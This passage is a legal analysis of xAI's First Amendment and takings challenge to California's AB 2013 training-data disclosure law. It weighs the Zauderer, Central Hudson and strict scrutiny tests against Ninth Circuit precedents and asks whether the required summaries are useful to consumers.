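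California legislators have considered a bill closer to what she wants. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced that February, would let copyright owners sue a developer that neither gave them a list of materials nor notified them as the bill required. They could claim $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged state lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Gray said that AI companies were collaborating more with copyright holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press.

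The illustrator's remaining option is a copyright lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal court allowed copyright owners to inspect OpenAI's training data for their work. But she would have to sue xAI before she could ask for the same access, so she would be suing without knowing whether xAI had trained Grok on her drawing.

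## Which free speech test applies to a required training data summary?

xAI came closest to winning on free speech, and the fate of that claim may depend on how strictly the courts examine AB 2013. A law that makes a company publish facts about its products regulates the company's speech, however dull the facts. But the First Amendment protects some speech more than other speech, so a judge has to choose among three tests before deciding whether such a law is constitutional.

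### The three tests

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a state to pass. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The test took shape in mid-twentieth-century civil liberties cases and is now the default for laws that regulate speech because of its content.

The Supreme Court set out an intermediate test in *Central Hudson* (1980), when it struck down New York's ban on advertisements by electric utilities promoting electricity use. The test applies to commercial speech, which at its core is speech proposing a sale or other transaction. The state must have a substantial interest, and its law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

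The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts from customers. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if it is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

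The choice of test often decides the case. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. State lawyers seem to agree about strict scrutiny. In the two Ninth Circuit cases most like xAI's, one about social media and the other about drug prices, neither California nor Oregon argued that its law could pass that test. Results under *Central Hudson* are harder to predict. A trial judge used it to strike down Oregon's drug pricing law, and the Ninth Circuit then used it to uphold the same law.

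In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited which disclosures qualify for *Zauderer*. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

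Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence. The Court rejected this notice too. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* governed the notice, because the notice would have failed even that test. California had not shown a real need for it, and centres would have had to fit 29 words into their advertisements in as many as 13 languages. But the Court said it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. California's supporters would say that training data summaries are disclosures of this kind.

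Judges have since treated scientific disputes as controversies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe cases in which courts blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2019, however, the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure. The court acknowledged the scientific disagreement but held that the notice did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy.

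### xAI's argument for strict scrutiny

In its motion, xAI began with the point that AB 2013 forces it to speak. The First Amendment protects a decision to stay silent, and xAI quoted the Supreme Court's *Hurley* decision (1995) to show that this protection covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". But shortly before those words, the Court made an exception for factual disclosures in commercial advertising, citing *Zauderer*.

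xAI then argued that the law is content-based, because it dictates what the company must write about. It cited *NIFLA* and *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their past collections had gone to charity.

These cases support xAI's general point but fit its situation less well. The licensed pregnancy centres had to post the state's own script, and the fundraisers had to interrupt their appeals with a figure that might put donors off. A developer writes its own summary and can put it on a separate web page, where it doesn't interrupt any other message. xAI also slightly overstated *NIFLA*. The Court did not need to apply strict scrutiny to the licensed centres' notice, because it found the notice would fail intermediate scrutiny.

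According to PPC Land, California's main response was that AB 2013 regulates commercial speech and so only has to pass the *Central Hudson* test. This argument works even if xAI is right that the law compels speech and is content-based. Nutrition label requirements also compel speech with specific content, and states are not expected to defend them under strict scrutiny.

The answer would be weaker if xAI could also show that California favours some viewpoints over others, because courts are especially suspicious of content regulation that does this. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court applied heightened scrutiny to a Vermont law that targeted drug companies' marketing, although Vermont had defended it as a regulation of commercial speech.

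xAI offered two kinds of evidence of favouritism, beginning with the exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems. In its view, California had decided that the training data behind those systems was important enough to keep secret, while the data behind a creative-writing model was not. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls this argument weak, and it is hard to find a viewpoint in the exemptions. A conservative chatbot and a progressive one have the same duty to publish. xAI cited *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), but there the Supreme Court warned that a law's reference to purpose can be a proxy for subject matter, which is not the same thing as viewpoint.

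The rest of the evidence came from an August 2024 Senate analysis of the bill. xAI quoted the words "identify and mitigate biases", which it took to be the law's purpose, and a harsher phrase about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The company argued that because a model draws its conclusions from its training data, California was indirectly trying to influence the model's views by exposing that data. This is plausible to a degree, since a developer that expects criticism for using a dataset may drop it. But almost any disclosure can lead to public criticism, including a list of ingredients, and that criticism doesn't show that the state has taken a side.

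### The social media case

xAI's best precedent involved another of Elon Musk's companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel about AB 587, a 2022 California law on social media. Companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million had to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated users' posts, and the attorney general had to publish the reports.

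Each company had to state whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. It also had to describe its policies on each category and count the posts it had flagged, removed or made less prominent. A company that left out required information could be fined up to $15,000 per violation per day.

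The trial judge refused X Corp. an injunction in December 2023. He conceded that the reports did not easily fit the definition of commercial speech, but he applied the *Zauderer* test and found that the law passed it. The Ninth Circuit reversed him about eight months later, holding that the parts of the law tied to the listed categories compelled non-commercial speech and would probably fail strict scrutiny.

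Smith reasoned that the reports did not propose a transaction. They also lacked at least two of the three features that courts look for in close cases under *Bolger*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision: the speech is an advertisement, it refers to a particular product, and the speaker has an economic motive. A platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for" them were different. A company that had to say whether it treated posts about election fraud as misinformation would reveal its position in a political argument.

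California replied that the law only provided transparency about a product. Smith responded, "transparency into what?" In a footnote, he rejected the idea that speech becomes commercial whenever it might help a consumer choose. Under that rule, he reasoned, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations because some users would want to know whether the site was likely to be politically skewed.

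### The drug price case

California's best precedent is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which Judge Lucy Koh wrote for a divided Ninth Circuit panel. It concerned a 2018 Oregon law that required manufacturers to report to a state agency when a prescription drug cost $100 or more for a month's supply and its price had risen by at least 10 per cent in the previous calendar year. The report had to give the factors behind the increase, the drug's price history, sales revenue, profit, manufacturing and marketing costs, and the ten highest prices paid for it abroad. The agency published the reports on its website but withheld trade secrets unless the public interest required their disclosure.

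PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, sued in 2019. The trial judge decided that the reports were commercial speech but too controversial for the *Zauderer* test, because companies had to justify themselves in a public argument about drug prices. He held that the law failed the *Central Hudson* test.

Koh agreed that the reports were commercial speech, even though they did not propose a transaction. They gave buyers "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, and Oregon had passed the law partly to help buyers negotiate. She wrote that the information had no independent expressive meaning outside drug transactions. A manufacturer's distribution costs mean little apart from the drug it is selling, unlike a platform's definition of hate speech, which matters even to people who will never use the platform.

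PhRMA objected that a company would have to give its opinion about why prices were high. Koh answered that the factors the company had considered were a matter of historical fact. Oregon had told the court that a short list would be enough, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Koh held that the law passed *Central Hudson*, so she did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

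Koh also distinguished laws that make companies report to the government from laws that make them address the public directly. She doubted that courts should start with strict scrutiny for reporting laws, since governments routinely require tax returns, accident reports and financial filings. But she did not settle that question, because Oregon would win even if courts treated both kinds alike.

### How the judge reached *Central Hudson*

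Bernal started from that distinction. He classed AB 2013 as a direct disclosure requirement because it makes developers publish the summaries themselves. As PPC Land described his reasoning, such a law generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech it requires is commercial. xAI had won much of its argument about compelled and content-based speech, but California could still avoid strict scrutiny.

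Bernal then decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech. According to the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he drew on *Stolfi* for the rule that a disclosure that doesn't propose a transaction can still be commercial speech if it informs the parties to an actual or potential one. He wrote that the summaries did this by giving people the information they needed to decide whether to use xAI's model or a rival's.

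He also traced the phrase about "implicit and explicit biases" to the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill whose arguments the Senate analysis had summarised. It did not come from a legislator or the statute. This deals with the harsher phrase but does not fully answer xAI's argument, because Senate Judiciary Committee staff had also listed finding bias among the summaries' benefits. A better answer is that none of the twelve topics concerns bias. Readers may look for bias in a summary, but the developer does not have to define it, admit to it or promise to reduce it.

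Bernal similarly wrote that there was "nothing political" about someone wanting to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but held that consumers were entitled to choose on that basis.

Bernal therefore applied *Central Hudson*. Under that test, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, because he could not yet tell how useful the summaries were to consumers or whether California had demanded more than it needed.

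### Which precedent is closer?

The table compares the three laws.

| | *X Corp.* | *Stolfi* | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The state, which publishes it | The state, which publishes most of it | The public, directly |
| Subject | Moderation of disputed content | Drug prices, costs and profits | Training data |
| Explanations required | How the company defines and handles each category | Factors behind a price increase | Purposes of the datasets and of any cleaning |
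| Finding on speech | Non-commercial | Commercial | Probably commercial |

AB 2013 is closer to the Oregon law on the point that mattered most in both cases, because a developer can give the size of its datasets or the dates it collected them without revealing its position on any political question. The two topics about purpose come closest to requiring reasons, and xAI has emphasised them on appeal. But they resemble Oregon's question about price increases more than California's questions about hate speech, because a developer can answer them with a reason that nobody is likely to object to, such as "We removed duplicates to improve accuracy."

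The copyright topic is harder to assess because AI companies and artists are fighting over the use of protected works, and a developer may need legal judgement to say whether its data is protected, as Meta's evasive answer showed. Still, a developer can disclose that a dataset contains copyrighted books without admitting infringement, and it remains free to add that it considers its use lawful.

On appeal, xAI argues that *Stolfi* differs because Oregon's manufacturers reported to the state, while AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information to the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed an amicus brief for California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, replies that this difference doesn't affect the points Bernal cited the case for. That seems right about the holding, since Koh found the drug reports commercial even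 assuming that reporting laws and direct disclosure laws are treated the same. Her more favorable remarks about reporting laws help California less.

The word "economic" is a bigger problem. Koh described the drug reports as "product-specific economic information", and prices are about as directly tied to a transaction as information can be, while training data is more like an ingredient. The nonprofit's brief quotes her phrase in full once, but replaces "economic" with an ellipsis when it applies the phrase to AB 2013.

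California has support for the wider reading. Koh herself cited cases in which courts treated health warnings and country-of-origin labels as commercial speech, and such warnings and labels describe a product without mentioning its price. At the February hearing, xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients, according to the nonprofit, although they did so to explain why it was a trade secret.

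### Should the judge have used *Zauderer*?

Accounts of the case conflict on whether xAI wanted the *Zauderer* test. The company's motion argued for strict scrutiny or, failing that, another heightened test, and did not list *Zauderer* among the cases it cited. xAI had no reason to ask for *Zauderer*, which is the more lenient test. But Bernal wrote that xAI considered it the appropriate standard, and PPC Land reported that he had declined to apply "the stricter *Zauderer* test xAI had urged". According to Sokhansanj, xAI's complaint asked for a narrower version of *Zauderer* that would not cover AB 2013. Bernal was probably referring to that part of the complaint.

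PPC Land reports that California argued for the *Central Hudson* test. If the state argued for no other test, neither party urged Bernal to use the most lenient one, which may help explain why he didn't.

In passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Bernal said that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which is nearly everything *Zauderer* requires. He did not apply that test because the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertisements. In *Milavetz* (2010), a case about advertisements for debt relief, the Court noted that it had used *Central Hudson* for advertising that was not inherently misleading. Bernal considered AB 2013 "even further afield" because it has nothing to do with correcting advertisements.

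That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites two 2019 decisions, one about warnings on sugary drink advertisements and the other about Berkeley's phone notice, in which the court held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception. Those decisions bound Bernal. A disclosure requirement can still fail, as the drinks warning did because it took up a fifth of each advertisement and San Francisco could not justify the burden. A page on a developer's website, by contrast, takes up no space in anything else the company publishes.

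The choice of test mattered more here than in *Stolfi*. Koh could skip *Zauderer* because Oregon's law passed the stricter test, but Bernal was unsure whether AB 2013 would. Under *Zauderer*, California would need to show only that the summaries are reasonably related to its interest in informing consumers, which would remove much of Bernal's doubt.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often opposes government restrictions on speech, also wants a more relaxed test. In an amicus brief filed on 22 July and summarised on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that states should have more leeway when a law helps accurate information about commercial products or services reach the public. The court would consider whether the law advances the state's interest in informing people and whether it unduly burdens the company's speech. The institute says xAI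 has not shown a violation under that standard.

Its argument relies on the reason for protecting commercial speech. The Supreme Court extended the First Amendment to advertising largely because customers benefit from information about what they can buy. A rule that adds accurate information serves the same purpose, and a company's wish to keep quiet about its product has less to do with freedom of conscience. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

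The institute's claim that transparency helps people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens" fits poorly with the rest of its case. Citizens may have good reasons to want to know how chatbots shape public debate, but the more a state relies on those reasons, the less its law looks like a regulation of commerce. Smith used the example of the managers' politics to warn against that kind of disclosure.

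### The case for a stricter test

Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part in *Stolfi*, and his opinion gives xAI a better argument than its claim about viewpoints. Bea would have asked whether the required information resembles what people disclose when they propose a sale. He argued that a price increase does but a company's pricing strategy does not, because nobody buying a Ford pickup expects the dealer to reveal the manufacturer's tariff forecasts or estimates of rivals' prices. He would have applied strict scrutiny to the parts of Oregon's law that required information about pricing strategy, and left alone the parts that required basic facts about each drug.

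xAI could say much the same about datasets. It doesn't advertise its sources, and it argues that it has no economic motive for publishing them. A summary of training data is not an advertisement either, so AB 2013 lacks the same two *Bolger* features that the social media reports lacked. Koh considered those features a poor guide to required disclosures, since a company rarely has an economic motive for publishing a warning about its own product. But the panel in *X Corp.* had used them for required disclosures only a year earlier.

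The footnote in *X Corp.* strengthens this argument. Bernal called the summaries commercial mainly because they could help people choose a model, but Smith had held that such relevance is not enough. Without a further limit, a state could require an AI company to publish almost anything about itself that a customer might find interesting, from its researchers' beliefs to its reasons for refusing certain questions.

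Part of that limit comes from Bernal's remarks about politics, and part from the connection between training data and the product. Some sellers also advertise their training data. Adobe, for instance, has promoted its Firefly image generator as trained on licensed and public-domain material. So even under Bea's approach, California could defend the topics on sources, licences and copyright as information a seller might well give a buyer. The topics about purpose would be harder to defend, as would anything that exposed a developer's strategy for choosing data.

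The Supreme Court may decide whether Koh or Bea was right. PhRMA has asked it to review *Stolfi*, and the case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day* because the Oregon agency has a new director. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the free speech question is whether a reporting law is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, so long as the law aims to correct "information asymmetries" about particular products. On 22 June the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026) writes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law* that they do this for only about a dozen petitions a term, and reads the request as a sign that they are thinking about taking the case.

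If the Court rejected Koh's approach, Bernal's finding would lose its main support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that California could still rely on the two 2019 decisions, which predate *Stolfi*. But those cases involved warnings to people looking at an advertisement or buying a phone. Such warnings are closer to a sale than a training data summary on a developer's website is, so a narrower definition of commercial speech could cover them and still exclude the disclosures AB 2013 requires.

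## Do training data summaries help consumers enough to justify the law?

xAI alleged that it was "far from clear" how the information AB 2013 would force it to disclose was "of any value to consumers at all". Bernal found this "not especially compelling". In the passage The Volokh Conspiracy published, he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that "no consumer is capable of making a useful evaluation" of xAI's models from information about their datasets, and that the law therefore advances no substantial government interest.

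That remark rejects only the extreme claim that nobody could use the information. A single hospital that chose a model partly because of its training data would disprove that claim. xAI's own wording was milder, expressing doubt that the information has value. Bernal's remark also refers to information about datasets in general. He was much less sure of the value of the high-level summaries that AB 2013 actually requires.

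### Applying *Central Hudson*

Under *Central Hudson*, AB 2013 must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Later Supreme Court cases explain how strict these requirements are. *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) concerned a Florida ban on accountants soliciting clients in person. The Court held that a state must show, not just speculate, that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it. *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) concerned a university's ban on sales parties in dormitories. The Court held that a reasonable fit is enough, even if a slightly narrower rule would also have worked. Both cases involved limits on what sellers could say, so they apply imperfectly to a disclosure law.

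California argues on appeal that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Popular AI reports that the state also makes a more specific argument, that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. This argument is safer for the state because transparency for its own sake looks a lot like "consumer curiosity", which Bernal said is generally not a substantial interest on its own.

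The best-known case on consumer curiosity, *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), concerned a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Federal regulators had found no significant difference between that milk and any other. Vermont said consumers wanted to know, and did not claim to be protecting anyone's health. The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont held that this was not enough to justify the requirement. Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could demand endless information about how companies make their products, because some customer will be curious about almost anything. The dissenting judge thought the majority had dismissed consumers' worries about health, cows and small farms as curiosity.

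Courts have been more receptive to disclosure laws when the information is relevant to a choice buyers already make. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, citing shoppers who prefer American products and the labels' usefulness during a food poisoning outbreak.

AB 2013 looks more like the meat labels than the milk labels. A model's training data affects what it can do, whereas Vermont couldn't point to a difference in the milk. A chatbot trained on very little Welsh, for example, will write bad Welsh. The consumer in Bernal's example, who checks for medical data before relying on a model, has a practical reason to want the information. Bernal also suggested that evidence might show California's interests "are not limited to transparency for its own sake".

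The harder part of the test is whether the summaries directly advance that interest. They do so only if someone reads a summary, learns something relevant to a decision, and then chooses differently or takes a precaution. This can easily fail, as in Bernal's example, where the broad categories in the large developers' summaries would not tell the consumer whether a model had learned from medical journals.

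California could reply that the companies are to blame for vague summaries. A court normally judges a law by what it requires, and a developer that names no source more specific than the public web may not be complying with AB 2013. But this argument would be more persuasive if the state had asked any developer to improve its summary. California would also have to read the law as requiring more than the term "high-level" might suggest.

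In its January motion, xAI called AB 2013 "plainly not narrowly tailored", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California could have limited the law to systems for medicine, finance or other high-stakes uses. It could also have required developers to report confidentially to a regulator, but that would not serve the law's purpose of informing consumers.

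xAI might do better by attacking particular topics. The period when a developer collected its data helps a reader judge how current a model is. The date the developer first used a dataset adds little to that, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing a chatbot by it. The number of data points is also of doubtful use, particularly when the law doesn't specify what counts as one. If a court found that some topics did nothing for consumers, it could bar California from enforcing those against xAI and leave the others in force.

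### Why a "distinct possibility" was not enough

Bernal left the questions of usefulness and tailoring open. He wrote that xAI might be able to show that the summaries have "limited utility" for important decisions, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this basis but found the information before him "insufficient" to conclude that it was likely to. Sokhansanj and Arnold think this limits California's victory, because *Central Hudson* lets a court consider whether the legislature required too much disclosure even if it could require some.

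Insufficient evidence is not an obvious reason for xAI to lose. Bernal quoted the rule that "the State must establish" that its law passes the test. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever has to prove a point at trial also has to prove it at the injunction stage. The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to speech in *Thalheimer v. City of San Diego* (2011), so once a challenger makes a colourable claim that a law infringes its freedom of speech, the government has to justify the law. If nobody knows whether the summaries help consumers, that should count against California, but Bernal counted it against xAI.

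xAI made a version of this complaint in May. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted in the district court, that Bernal had acknowledged this interest was not sufficient, and that he had then refused the injunction on speculation about what California might someday prove. The last part is a fair description of a ruling that says "It simply remains to be seen." The first part is less fair. Helping someone decide which model to trust with a medical question is a more substantial aim than satisfying curiosity, even if the state has yet to show that the summaries achieve it.

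California responds on appeal that the summaries do serve its interest. It also asks for a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, and a more lenient test would require less evidence from the state.

Even under *Central Hudson*, a state doesn't always need a study to justify limits on commercial speech. The Supreme Court said in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995) that history, consensus and "simple common sense" could sometimes be enough. Bernal's "strains credulity" remark rests on common sense. It is good support for the claim that some consumers could benefit, but much weaker support for the need for all twelve topics. The Ninth Circuit can also uphold an order for a reason the judge didn't give, so a mistake about the burden of proof would not automatically win xAI its injunction.

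The "serious questions" test for an injunction might have suited this claim better than the one xAI relied on. The balance of hardships looked unfavourable to xAI on the facts, but the Ninth Circuit held in its 2019 decision on San Francisco's sugary drink warnings that raising serious First Amendment questions itself tips the hardships sharply in the challenger's favour. Under that rule, xAI could have used Bernal's doubts as a reason to suspend the law. California would presumably have answered that a web page burdens xAI far less than the warnings would have burdened the drinks companies.

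### What a careful reader could find out

Outsiders have supplied some of the evidence that was missing in March. CAIDP, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers filed an amicus brief in July. As quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that undisclosed training data can conceal problems that "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone". These problems include personal information, illegal material, contaminated tests and data that doesn't suit the model's intended task. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and its coalition make some of the same points and add examples from business.

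Both briefs argue persuasively that training data matters, but AB 2013's summaries would be much more likely to expose some of these problems than others.

The law deals with personal data most directly, since developers must disclose whether their datasets include any. The coalition points out that a chatbot can sometimes be made to repeat an email address or phone number from its training data. This disclosure doesn't help anyone choose between large chatbots, because all of them were probably trained on personal data. The list of sources can be more useful. xAI and OpenAI both list data from users, which a lawyer would want to know before pasting a client's contract into a chatbot. But she might learn the same thing from the company's privacy policy, which should also explain how to opt out.

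Test contamination happens when questions from a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of unfamiliar questions and has memorised 20 of the 100 questions on a test. It will get those 20 right, plus about 48 of the other 80, and score about 68. A buyer who relied on the scores would choose it over a model that scored 65 without contamination, even though the second model is better at answering unfamiliar questions.

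Outsiders can find some contamination by testing a model with new questions of the same difficulty, but that takes time and money. The collection dates disclosed under AB 2013 sometimes offer a cheaper check. If a developer stopped collecting data in March and the test came out in May, the training data shouldn't contain the test questions unless the developer obtained them privately. If collection is "continuing", as several large developers report, the dates can't rule out contamination.

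The coalition cites 2023 research by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who found child sexual abuse images in datasets used to train image generators. Thiel examined LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than five billion images, and identified over 3,000 suspected cases. Some of the law's supporters argue in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that the public knows about such problems only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset.

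None of the twelve topics asks about illegal images, and a developer may not know that it has any, so a summary would help only if it named the dataset. A parent who read "LAION-5B" could search for the name and find Thiel's research within a minute, but "images from the public web" would not lead them to it. The coalition also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child abuse, an increase of 26,362 per cent on 2024, which implies 13 videos that year. The increase shows how urgent the problem has become, but it measures what people do with AI models and is weak evidence of what a training data summary could prevent.

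The summaries may also be too vague to show whether a developer removed **dangerous knowledge** from its training data. CAIDP argues that removing certain material is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. Developers must disclose whether they cleaned their data and why. But a developer could answer "Yes, for quality and safety", and a biosecurity researcher still wouldn't know whether it had removed papers on virology.

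The coalition's clearest examples of gaps in coverage are a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would be wrong about weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on patients over a certain age, which might miss illness in the young. They show that bias is often a technical fault unrelated to politics, which helps answer xAI's claim that California wants to police its models' opinions. But AB 2013 covers only generative AI, so it probably would not apply to a system that only predicts traffic, reads scans or ranks job candidates. The coalition also cites lawsuits over hiring tools as a reason for companies to want more information about what they buy, but the Legislature dropped most of those tools from the bill in August 2024.

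Better examples exist within the law's scope. Pepperleaf, the invented recipe company, disclosed that its web pages came from English-language cooking sites. A cook who wanted authentic Sichuan recipes could infer that the model had learned mostly from what English speakers write about Sichuan food. That is useful to the cook, and the company disclosed it in four words without telling rivals anything they couldn't have guessed.

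Businesses probably have the most to gain from the summaries. The coalition mentions financial advisers, who may have a compliance problem if a tool was trained on confidential market information, and companies worried about liability for copyright or health privacy. These buyers have a reason to read the summaries carefully and staff who can understand them. Large buyers can also ask the developer directly, or refuse to sign a contract until they get an answer. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI already offer some customers protection against copyright claims, which suggests that developers respond to big customers' worries without a disclosure law. The summaries may matter most to small businesses, such as a dentist with two employees, because they have the same worries but no bargaining power.

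### Who reads documentation, and what they infer from it

The coalition gives reasons why people might want to read a summary but no figures on how many do. Research on other online documents suggests that few will. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it. If people opened AB 2013 summaries at the same rate, 1,000 to 2,000 of every million Californians choosing a chatbot would open one.

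Even consumers who read the summaries may not notice bias in the data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 769 participants, who looked at sample training data for a prototype system that reads facial expressions. In one version, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad faces were Black. A system trained on those pictures might learn to associate race with mood. Most participants didn't notice the bias. They were more likely to notice it when they saw the system perform worse for one group than another.

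This casts some doubt on Bernal's common-sense view. The participants saw actual examples from the data, far more than AB 2013 requires, and still missed a pattern that an expert would have caught. The study also complicates the researchers' claim that outputs alone are not enough, since ordinary people in it learned more from the outputs. The two findings are compatible, because experts and casual users look for different things. But they suggest a summary aimed at specialists might do more good than one aimed at everybody.

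Some evidence does suggest that disclosure can help consumers. Erlei and colleagues (2026), whom the coalition cites on how little AI buyers know compared with sellers, had people choose among AI systems in a simulated market, varying the share of bad systems and how much sellers had to reveal. They found that uncertainty about quality put people off using AI, and that even partial disclosure could improve their decisions. The title, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, refers to an old economic idea that buyers who can't spot bad cars won't pay a fair price for good ones. But disclosure in the simulated market gave buyers some information about quality, whereas buyers learn almost nothing from "trillions of tokens" because every serious competitor can say it.

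People who choose models for a living may respond differently from ordinary users. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with more downloads. The study doesn't isolate the effect of information about training data, and a well-documented model may just look more professional. Still, the result suggests that some people read model cards before choosing a model.

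Disclosure can also help people who never read it. A journalist or reviewer may read a summary and pass on the interesting part, as Johnston did with Anthropic's. A company may also change its product because it expects someone to read the disclosure. Trans fat labelling is the usual example. US food labels have had to list trans fat since 2006, and government researchers found that its average level in white adults' blood fell by 58 per cent between 2000 and 2009. Lawsuits, publicity and local bans probably contributed, but many manufacturers changed their recipes so that they could list zero trans fat, which also benefited shoppers who never read the label.

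Training data summaries lack a number like that. A developer could advertise "no unlicensed data", and a few might. Most of the other topics have no answer that a company would be embarrassed to give or eager to improve.

### Is a harmless summary also a useless one?

California's defence against the trade secrets claim could hurt its case more than the argument about curiosity. The state emphasises how little AB 2013 demands, and Popular AI reports that the state's lawyers say the law calls only for high-level descriptions. But a summary too general to help a competitor may also be too general to help a customer, which would make it hard for California to show that the law directly advances its interest. If the state instead stresses how much consumers will learn, xAI can say that the burden is greater than the state admits.

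The published summaries give this argument some force, since they offer a consumer little basis for preferring one chatbot to another.

One argument is that a light burden needs only a modest benefit to justify it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology notes that xAI called the law "onerous and economically devastating" without explaining the burden, although the company already publishes model cards for Grok and has a reported value of $250 billion. A short web page costs a company of that size almost nothing. If it helps a few thousand people or a few hundred businesses, that might be a reasonable fit. This argument is stronger under *Zauderer*, where courts consider whether a disclosure is unduly burdensome, than under *Central Hudson*, where the state must show a material benefit even if compliance costs little.

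Another answer is that customers and competitors want different details. A rival would mainly want the kind of detail that Pepperleaf left out, such as its filtering rules and how heavily it relied on each dataset, which few customers would care about. A customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical journals, whether its developer paid for the pictures and whether the data stops in 2024. A rival could guess most of this or find it out by testing the model. A law could therefore, in principle, require summaries that inform customers without helping rivals much.

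The same distinction answers the charge that xAI contradicts itself by calling the information worthless to consumers but valuable to competitors. Both claims can be true, just as a restaurant's list of suppliers can be valuable to a competing restaurant but of no interest to most diners.

Some details that would help the public would also help xAI's competitors, especially the names of sources. If xAI named the picture libraries it licenses, an illustrator could check whether they include the one that carries her work, but a competitor could also seek licenses from the same libraries.

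## Does the law take trade secrets without paying for them?

xAI's property claim relies on the Takings Clause, the part of the Fifth Amendment that requires compensation. The company has to show that details of its training data are property in the first place. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of datasets and their uses as "valuable precisely because they are not public".

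### How a secret can be property

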